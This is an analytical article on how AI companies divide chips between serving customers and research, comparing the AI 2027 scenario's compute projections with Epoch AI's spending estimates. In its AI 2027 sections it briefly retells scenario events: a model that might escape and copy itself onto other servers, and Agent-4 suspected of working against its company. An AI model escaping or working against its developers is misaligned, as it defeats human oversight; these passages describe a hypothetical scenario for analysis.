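# Selling AI agents or reserving compute for AI research during a takeoff

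## The choice between selling AI services and using the chips for research

An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can use an hour on one of its AI chips either to serve customers or to do research. It can run a finished model to handle a customer's request, such as finding a bug in the customer's software, and charge for the work. Or it can run an experiment, such as a small trial of a new training method, which earns nothing that day but may make the next model better or cheaper to run. The largest companies divide the equivalent of a million or more chips between these uses, and the split affects both their income and how fast their models improve.

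AI companies use the same chips to run their products and their experiments. If AI systems come to do most of the research, those systems will run on the same chips too. Companies in other industries also weigh present sales against research, but their research and production rarely need the same machines.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second in theory. One Nvidia GB200 equals about 2.5 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 equals about two thirds of an H100e. OpenAI used roughly 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.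 Epoch AI estimates that a company with one million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. For a leading model, this can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which uses compute every time someone asks a question.

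Serving compute is the compute used to run inference for outside customers, such as a paid request to a coding assistant. Research compute is everything a company uses internally for experiments, training, data generation and running AI researchers, which includes a good deal of inference. The training runs that produce finished models are a small part of research compute. Epoch AI found that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Serving and research overlap slightly, because a company may later train on the answers it gave to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, counts this overlap separately, at 2% of the total in a made-up example.

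Automated AI research is AI research done mostly by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent might write the code for a new training method, start ten small runs to test it, read the results and plan the next ten. Both the agent and its experiments use compute, and the experiments are likely to use more. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to use two to six times as much compute on experiments as on running the AI researchers during 2027.

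The research multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more out of the same chips. With a multiplier of 4, a company makes a year's worth of progress in three months. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. For instance, agents find a way to train models with less compute, the company uses it to train better agents, and those agents find the next improvement sooner.

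The last term, opportunity cost, comes from economics and means the value of the best use given up when compute goes to another use. Suppose a company rents a chip for $2 an hour and could earn $10 an hour by serving customers with it. If the company runs an experiment instead, the opportunity cost is $10 an hour in lost sales. The $2 rent doesn't count because the company pays it either way. If the company serves customers, the opportunity cost is the value of the experiment it could have run. That experiment has no market price, so informed people can disagree widely about how to divide the compute.

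### Why serving and research compete

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 industry analysis, starts from the fact that electricity costs far less than chips. An owner who has already paid for chips will therefore run them anyway and only has to decide what to run on them.

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, for example, grew less than investors expected in a quarter when customers wanted more capacity than it supplied. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said Microsoft gave chips first to its own applications, then to research and product development, and left the remainder for Azure. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters.

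AI developers have little idle compute to ease this conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company does not have hundreds of thousands of idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Even at Ai2, a research institute without a mass-market chatbot business, engineers built a scheduler to keep the chips fully occupied, according to its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*.

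Buying more chips would ease the conflict, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a company's stock of chips is roughly fixed over a few months. The company must also commit to capacity before it knows what customers will want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand falls short, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic has at times capped customers' use at peak hours instead. *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still short of compute at the end of September.

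Despite the shortage, a rich company can try to outbid others for chips that already exist, since even OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Stratechery expected Anthropic to do this and to pay a high price. Some smaller buyers seem to have more compute than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who described AI startups with surplus capacity. Even a surplus server has an opportunity cost, which is the rent it would earn.

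Companies have to choose between selling AI services and doing research because chips are scarce and the same chips can be used for either. The clearest evidence that companies can move chips between the two comes from 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division and slowed the release of other features, as Okemwa reported in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later complained more generally that demand for products was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns each job to a suitable chip among four makes and several cloud providers, according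 to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

It is less certain how freely companies move chips between research and deployment from day to day. Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, has described the two as constantly competing within companies. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that research teams receive a budget in advance and queue enough experiments to use all of it, so chips do not move back and forth with each swing in demand. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits with the Ghibli episode, which Altman called unnatural. Companies probably set the division in their plans and revise it between plans only under pressure.

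### Where chips cannot easily move

Some chips suit inference much better than training. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to reload the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. Training processes many tokens at once, so it depends more on arithmetic speed. Dean sketches a future inference chip that equals 100 H100s in arithmetic but 200 in memory speed. A company that moved this chip from serving customers to training would go from the equivalent of 200 H100s to 100. OpenAI now has its own inference chip and published the first measurements in August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

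This obstacle matters less as research becomes automated. Automated researchers run on inference, as does much data generation, so a company can move an inference chip from serving customers to running its own agents without any loss. Dean expects the leading company to run its AI researchers mostly on inference chips. Experiments that involve training would still need chips suited to training.

The location of the chips also affects what research they can be used for. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and Dean doubts that OpenAI's chips, spread over several suppliers' data centres, could have been used for a much larger run than the one he estimates for 2024. Chips that serve customers from scattered sites can still be used for small experiments.

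Cloud partners operate some of the chips that serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to customers. When a business uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic earns revenue from those chips but may lack the operational control to switch them to research, according to Epoch AI. Such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The fleet Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models was at most about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own. Anthropic has also warned investors that its suppliers, which develop AI themselves, could put their own needs first.

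Contracts with customers can also tie up chips, though usually for less time than their stated end dates suggest. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, has agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. But either party may leave with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), so SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok in about three months. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. That right belongs to the customers, though, and a company that cuts them off to make room for research may not get them back.

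### Sales first or research first

People who favour selling argue that sales speed up research by paying for the next generation of chips. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a megawatt of computing capacity costs a company $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company that spends $10 on inference capacity can thus take in $50 and put the profit into training.

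That is a best case for chips that serve customers. Across its whole business, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini's account of its prospectus. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. Stratechery concludes that the companies with the most compelling products will win the users, and with them the money to outbid others for compute. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's managers have recently told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star". Worry about a coming share sale seems to explain this better than any theory of research.

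The opposing view is that early research during a takeoff is worth more than any revenue. An improvement found this month speeds up the work of every later month, whereas revenue helps only once the chips it buys are running. If a new data centre takes eighteen months to open and the research multiplier is 4 throughout, the company that paid for it will have made as much progress as in six years at the old pace before it can use the new chips. AI 2027 builds on this reasoning, and Dean expects the leading company to delay releases in 2027 because its newest models will be so useful inside the company.

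Anthropic's prospectus lends some support to the premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. But Anthropic still sells its models, so the prospectus is not an argument for ending sales.

Advocates of research can also argue that a company may raise money from investors instead of customers. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion held by Anthropic, which is less than a quarter of the $542 billion to $567 billion that Forlini reports it has committed to future compute and infrastructure. Investors may be slow to supply the rest to a company that has stopped selling AI services. If the takeoff came late, or the multiplier stayed low, such a company would end up with fewer chips than a rival that had kept its customers. The choice therefore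 depends largely on how long it takes to turn revenue into chips, and on how much research slows when a company diverts some of its chips to customers.

A company can also split its chips between selling AI services and doing research. Distillation, or training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, lets it serve more customers with each chip.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to sell more, but they are looking for a way to slow research down that outsiders can verify, whereas both camps above aim for faster research. In their example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%.

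## What the AI 2027 scenario assumes about sales, research and releases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. By 2027 those models do most of the company's research, and its managers have to decide how many chips to give them and which models to sell. Most of the figures behind that decision come from Dean's *Compute Forecast*.

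### How OpenBrain divides its compute

Dean estimated how OpenAI divided its compute among uses in 2024 and projected those shares forward for whichever company leads. The figures in brackets are each share multiplied by the company's average compute in that period, in H100e.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% (80,000) | 28% (1.1 million) | 13% (1.95 million) |
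| Experiments | 4% (10,000) | 6% (240,000) | 35% (5.25 million) |
| Running AI researchers | 1% (2,500) | 4% (160,000) | 6% (900,000) |
| Training runs | 40% (100,000) | 40% (1.6 million) | 20% (3 million) |
| Generating training data | 20% (50,000) | 20% (800,000) | 22% (3.3 million) |
| Monitoring | 2% (5,000) | 2% (80,000) | 4% (600,000) |
| Total | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

Monitoring means using cheaper models to check larger models' output. The last column applies if the company is still racing its rivals at the end of 2027 and has not slowed down for safety.

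The company's total compute grows 60-fold between 2024 and the end of 2027, so the compute used to serve customers grows about 24-fold even though its share of the total falls by more than half. Dean's rounded figures for serving compute are 75,000 chips in 2024 and 2 million at the end of 2027.

OpenBrain therefore rarely has to take chips away from customers. Between 2026 and the last quarter of 2027, it gains 11 million H100e, of which about 5 million go to experiments and only 0.8 million to customers. Serving compute shrinks only once, from about 2.2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027 to just under 2 million in the fourth. To make the same cut in the customers' share, from 28% to 13%, a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to withdraw more than half of the chips its customers were using.

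In AI 2027, the share of compute used to serve customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 20% in the first quarter of 2027, stays close to that for two more quarters, and then falls to 13%. The share used for experiments rises from 6% to 14% at the start of 2027 and by seven percentage points each quarter after that.

The share of compute for training falls even more than the share for serving customers. Dean expects no large run in 2027 of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Instead, OpenBrain keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026. New chips go mainly to experiments, which Dean expects to become the bottleneck once AI agents supply plenty of research labour. The share for running those agents stays at 6%, because more agents would leave too little compute for their experiments. Dean assigns 97% of the internal work to making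 models more capable and 3% to alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

Dean expects the customers' share of compute to fall, partly because OpenBrain delays its releases and partly because some new abilities, such as defending computer networks automatically, may be too sensitive to sell widely. Companies and institutions would probably pay high prices for early access to these abilities, and a few such customers would need fewer chips than a mass market. Dean also expects businesses to provide a growing part of the revenue as the main product changes from a chatbot to an agent that works like a remote employee.

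The starting figure for 2024 rests on a rough check. Dean assumed that 75,000 H100s served OpenAI's customers at a tenth of their theoretical speed, which would let them process about 2 trillion tokens a day. Altman wrote in February 2024 that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. Dean assumed that this volume roughly tripled by the middle of the year, then quadrupled when OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models, and that customers sent in about as many tokens as they received. These assumptions also give an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day for the year. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the growth rates are guesses too.

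### Which models OpenBrain sells, and when

In late 2025 OpenBrain's best public model is Agent-0. The company has already built a better one, Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research. At first OpenBrain uses Agent-1 only internally, and by early 2026 the model has made algorithmic progress 50% faster. OpenBrain puts Agent-1 on sale after several competitors have released models at least as good as Agent-0, including one that anyone can download.

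In late 2026 the competitors seem to be catching up again. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for businesses to adapt. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they leave out smaller releases for brevity, so customers would see new models more often than the scenario describes.

The policy changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that, if the model escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to break into other servers and copy itself there. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but Kokotajlo and colleagues make clear that the real reason is research, and they put "responsibly" in quotation marks when they describe the decision. In a note, they add that Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, so OpenBrain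 has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and that companies often wait a few months between getting a result and releasing a model.

In AI 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials officially know what Agent-2 can do, but Chinese spies also know, and they steal a copy in February. The secrecy leaves the public further behind with each new model. OpenBrain cites a model's ability to speed up AI research as a danger when it wants to keep the model secret.

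Agent-3 follows in March and raises the research multiplier to 4. OpenBrain intends to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future, so the safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse by customers. OpenBrain had also agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only deployment outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. Officials in Washington take some comfort that Agent-3 won't put anyone out of work yet, because it isn't for sale.

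In July 2027 other American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled model it designed so that serving customers would not delay its internal work. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is weaker, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

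A week before releasing Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain gives it to outside evaluators. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can apparently guide amateurs in designing one. OpenBrain still sells the model, and the scenario treats this as tolerable as long as it runs on the company's own servers, where customers can't easily get around its safeguards. Agent-2 posed a different danger, so the decisions about the two models are not strictly inconsistent. But the timing of OpenBrain's releases follows its competitors much more closely than it follows any safety finding.

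OpenBrain's policy amounts to selling a model that beats whatever its rivals sell and keeping anything better for research. From January to July 2027, OpenBrain sells only models from the Agent-1 family while its internal models advance by two generations. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no figure for the revenue OpenBrain forgoes during those months, so the scenario lacks the calculation that would justify the decision.

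The compute figures fit this policy. Agent-3-mini transforms the software industry in the third quarter of 2027, yet Dean expects serving compute to rise only from 1.7 million to 2.2 million H100e. OpenBrain needs few extra chips because the new model takes little compute to run. Dean also expects the most capable models to shrink from about 10 trillion parameters early in the year to 2 trillion at the end, as researchers find more efficient designs. A model with fewer parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, needs less compute for each token.

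### What the sales bring in

Dean projects revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, up from OpenAI's revenue of about $4 billion in 2024. The projection extends OpenAI's early growth, with the rate falling gradually from 300% a year in 2024 to 211% in 2027. Revenue grows 35-fold in three years, somewhat more than serving compute does.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own projection for the scenario, in which OpenBrain's revenue reaches $100 billion in mid-2027. According to Dean's summary, FutureSearch looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. That time had been getting shorter, and four years would be a record but in line with the trend. FutureSearch also estimated the demand and prices for different kinds of agent, from customer service representatives to researchers.

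The mid-2027 revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the scenario's release dates. OpenBrain would have to reach $100 billion before or just as Agent-3-mini goes on sale, mostly by selling models it released in 2026. By then, competitors only a few months behind would be selling something similar. The projection for 2026 seems more plausible, because Anthropic's actual revenue in the second quarter of 2026 already corresponded to about $46 billion a year.

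The story and its supplement give different revenue figures for 2026. In the online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion that year and spends $40 billion on compute, leaving sales $5 billion short of the compute cost. Dean's supplement has the same compute cost but revenue of $45 billion, which is $5 billion more than the cost. Dean also expects the company to be earning at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. That fits the lower figure better, because a company that triples its revenue every year ends each year earning at a rate far above its average for that year.

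Dean's cost figures also vary. The table of compute use lists spending of $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, while the financial projection lists $40 billion and $100 billion. Dean projects revenue of $140 billion for 2027, which would cover either figure. If that revenue arrives, OpenBrain can pay for its compute in the year it gives customers the smallest share of it.

Sales matter most in the scenario before the takeoff. Dean links revenue in late 2026 to the leading company's decision to start building its own data centres. The company spends about $90 billion on them to acquire 6% of the world's AI compute. Large revenues also encourage partners such as Microsoft and Amazon to build more. By the time OpenBrain turns towards research in 2027, its earlier sales have helped to bring in chips that it can then reserve for that work.

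### Other ways of getting chips and releasing models

The story has two endings, which begin to differ in October 2027. By then OpenBrain is using Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Some of the company's researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against the company, and a committee of managers and officials votes on whether to continue using it.

In the race ending they continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain uses Agent-5 internally from November. In December it starts selling restricted access, at a high price, to senior politicians, officials and military leaders, while other customers choose from software and smaller models that Agent-5 has designed. The general public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus expect a stage between secrecy and general release, in which a company sells its best model to a few important customers.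 Serving them would take little compute, which may help explain why serving compute falls in Dean's last quarter.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can follow. The company loses its lead, but the president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to make the five trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The sellers accept nominal payments, so the increase depends very little on OpenBrain's revenue. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with a model called Safer-4 in April 2028 and releases a smaller version to the public in May. Dean's table has no column for this ending, so it is unclear how much of OpenBrain's larger supply of compute would serve customers.

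China's leading developer in the story, DeepCent, also gets its chips from a government. By mid-2026 a group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI compute, and much of the rest runs services such as recommendation algorithms for social networks. A year later DeepCent has nearly all of China's AI compute. Its research still advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain alone has 20%. AI 2027 evidently makes the untested assumption that a company with more chips can serve customers and still outpace a rival that reserves nearly all its compute for research.

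Dean and Larsen's example company starts with about a fifth of its compute going to customers. In AI 2027, the customer share is 28% in 2026 and doesn't fall to a fifth until early 2027.

### How far the authors stand by these figures

Dean calls the section on compute use "a best guess not an informed forecast", but describes the sections on how many chips the world will produce and who will have them as "uncertain but informed". The estimate of OpenBrain's total compute is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how OpenBrain divides it between customers and research. Dean also based the division on the assumption that AI progresses as quickly as it does in the story, so the table isn't evidence that reserving chips for research would cause such progress.

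Some of the figures are inconsistent. To estimate monitoring, Dean assumes that a model using a tenth of the compute checks half of all tokens, so he adds the shares for customers and AI researchers and divides by 20. This gives about 1% for the last quarter of 2027, but the table lists 4%. In the online edition from AI Futures Project, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027, whereas Dean gets 400,000 copies from the same share in that quarter. The two documents agree more closely on experiments, which use 25% of compute in June in the online edition, between Dean's 21% for the second quarter and 28% for the third.

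Up to 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test results. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think events could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. They say they are predicting what a company would do and do not endorse many of the choices they describe. OpenBrain's release policy is therefore their guess about how a company would behave under competition, and it may differ from the policy that would serve the company best.

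In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although vaguer statements would have been more likely to come true. They thought specific hypotheses were worth working out even when a particular one was unlikely. An exact figure, such as 13% for customers, is best read as one of those hypotheses.

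The timeline behind AI 2027 has changed several times. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which OpenBrain has in March 2027 in the story, was 2030. In July 2025 the authors made the median in their forecast a year and a half later.

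The forecasts have since moved back toward the scenario's timeline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a slightly lower bar than the original scenario's superhuman coder.

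The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions with events and finds that real progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The update rates the early-2026 chapter on coding as very accurate, but China has not merged its AI companies as the following chapter predicted. The forecasting model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI with newly discovered methods, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The forecast dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would push them back.

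These updates concern the speed of progress and do not change Dean's division of compute, but that division affects one of the new forecasting methods. The forecasters now use the leading company's revenue as one of three ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. They found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities, and they extrapolated that relationship. They acknowledge that this leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that goes to inference, and they try to allow for these by assuming slower growth. Their median for current growth is five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

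If a company behaved like OpenBrain, judging its progress by its sales would become less reliable just as the takeoff began. OpenBrain withholds its best models and gives customers a shrinking share of its chips, so its revenue in early 2027 reflects what Agent-1 can do and gives little indication of what Agent-3 can do. An outsider relying on sales would think the company was further from automating research than it was.

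## How AI companies have divided their compute since 2024

OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in 2024 and about half in 2025. The AI 2027 scenario instead has the leading company's serving share falling slightly, from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Most of the evidence comes from financial documents that journalists have seen. The rest comes from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public. Epoch AI's estimates below are based on this material and measure compute by the money spent on it.

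| Company and period | Research | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

### Where the figures come from

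The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents it shared with investors that September. Press reports on OpenAI's finances listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. Inference would make up 23% of the total if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, or 31% if the $1 billion was the whole cost.

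The documents also relied on forecasts for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI finds them plausible but warns against treating them as completely reliable. OpenAI lost a lot of money that year, so it must have spent much more than its revenue of about $3.7 billion, which was roughly twice the reported cost of inference.

There is less detail for 2025. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI describes OpenAI's split that year as roughly even. Each amount in the table is half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing.

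OpenAI's audited accounts offer a loose check. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese news report, 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), adds that about $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs. The research figure is larger than OpenAI's entire compute bill of $16.3 billion, so it must include a lot besides compute, such as researchers' pay. The remaining $9 billion or so, close to half the size of the compute bill, presumably went mostly on running the service, though it may also include payments to partners.

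Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic on reports by The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of providing a service. On revenue of $4.5 billion, a 40% margin leaves $2.7 billion of costs, all of which Epoch AI treated as inference. A 50% margin would put inference at 35% of combined training and inference spending, and a 30% margin would put it at 43%. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

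The total is better supported than the split. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches a reported figure for Anthropic's cloud spending, although that figure also comes from The Information. Anthropic's prospectus is a better check. It lists $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile on an investment research site. That would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible given that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the following quarter.

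The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are the most reliable in the table because they come from published accounts, but they are the least informative about a company like OpenBrain. Both companies had little paid usage to serve, with revenue of $53 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai in the periods shown. They also publish most of their models, so other firms can run those models on other chips. Z.ai also owns some hardware, but its reported research spending covers only compute bought from outside suppliers.

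Google's and Meta's splits are harder to determine because their AI laboratories share chips with other parts of the business. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outsiders and also runs Gemini models for business customers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Neither figure separates the compute used for research from the compute used to run models for customers.

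### What the research compute was for

Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, the runs that produce the models companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what companies paid for these final runs. They divided the number of operations each run needed by the speed that chips reach in practice, then multiplied the resulting hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. They matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, because companies pay for training before they release a model.

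Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's research spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of its video generator, Hailuo, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without Hailuo the share is about 12%, but Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because they could not also subtract the cost of Hailuo's experiments from total research spending.

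The OpenAI figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the same rental prices, that would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest cost would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's research spending that year.

These results fit poorly with how AI 2027 divides research compute. Dean assigned 40% of the leading company's total compute in 2024 to training runs, 20% to generating data and 4% to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, only 7% of its total. The categories differ, since Dean's training runs may also include unreleased models and trial runs before the final one. But even if OpenAI spent 20% on generating data, nearly half of its spending is left after subtracting that, serving and final runs. Unless unreleased models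 used almost all of the remainder, experiments took far more than 4%.

In the scenario, the share of compute for experiments rises to 35% by the end of 2027, and half of the share for training runs could be moved to experiments. A company whose final training runs take only 7% of its compute would free much less by cutting them, so it would have to take the compute from other research, new chips or customers.

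### The comparison with AI 2027

For 2024, the scenario roughly matches the evidence on serving. The 33% in Dean's table is somewhat above Epoch AI's 26% but close to the 31% that results if OpenAI's $1 billion for research needs no adjustment. Dean's estimate of 75,000 to 80,000 H100s is also compatible with the evidence, since $1.8 billion would rent between 68,000 and 137,000 of them for a year at $1.50 to $3 an hour.

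The gap in 2025 is much larger. To match the scenario's 30%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $4.9 billion on serving that year, but an even split implies about $8 billion. OpenAI's total spending on compute rose by $9.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and about two thirds of the increase went to serving customers. In AI 2027, just over a quarter of the compute that the leading company adds between 2024 and 2026 goes to serving customers.

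OpenAI had around 2.7 times as much compute for research in 2025 as in 2024, even though research got only half of the total, because the company's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. Research compute would have grown more if fewer people had wanted to use ChatGPT, which fits Brockman's complaint about product demand.

One of several possible problems with this comparison is that the scenario's figures are in chips and the estimates are in dollars. If OpenAI paid more for chips that served customers than for research chips, the spending figures would overstate the share of compute that served customers. But for serving customers to take 30% of the compute and 50% of the spending, each unit of serving compute would have to cost 2.3 times as much as a unit of research compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents most of its compute on long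 contracts, so a difference that large is unlikely.

Anthropic's spending is a less reliable guide to its chips. In 2025 its cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, but according to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's data centre capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. If Anthropic tends to use cheaper chips for serving than for research, or the reverse, the 40% in the table is off by an unknown amount.

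Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A dollar spent on research therefore buys fewer completed operations. This matters little for the choice between selling and reserving compute, since a chip idle between experiments is as unavailable to customers as a busy one.

The OpenAI figures presumably also leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. For 2024, Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's inference costs were significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own. If they were equal, the combined serving share would be 42% instead of 26%. For 2025, Epoch AI suggested in its May 2026 newsletter that Microsoft's inference would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, and 50% at most, though 25% is a high estimate in the documentation from September.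 Adding 25% would raise the 2025 serving share from about 50% to 60%.

Including Microsoft's inference therefore raises the figure in both years. If Microsoft's inference in 2024 was no larger than OpenAI's own, counting it only in that year would still show an increase, from at most about 42% in 2024 to about 50% in 2025. Leaving it out in both years is also more useful here, because OpenAI can't move the chips Microsoft uses for inference to research. OpenAI hasn't received a share of the revenue from those chips since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

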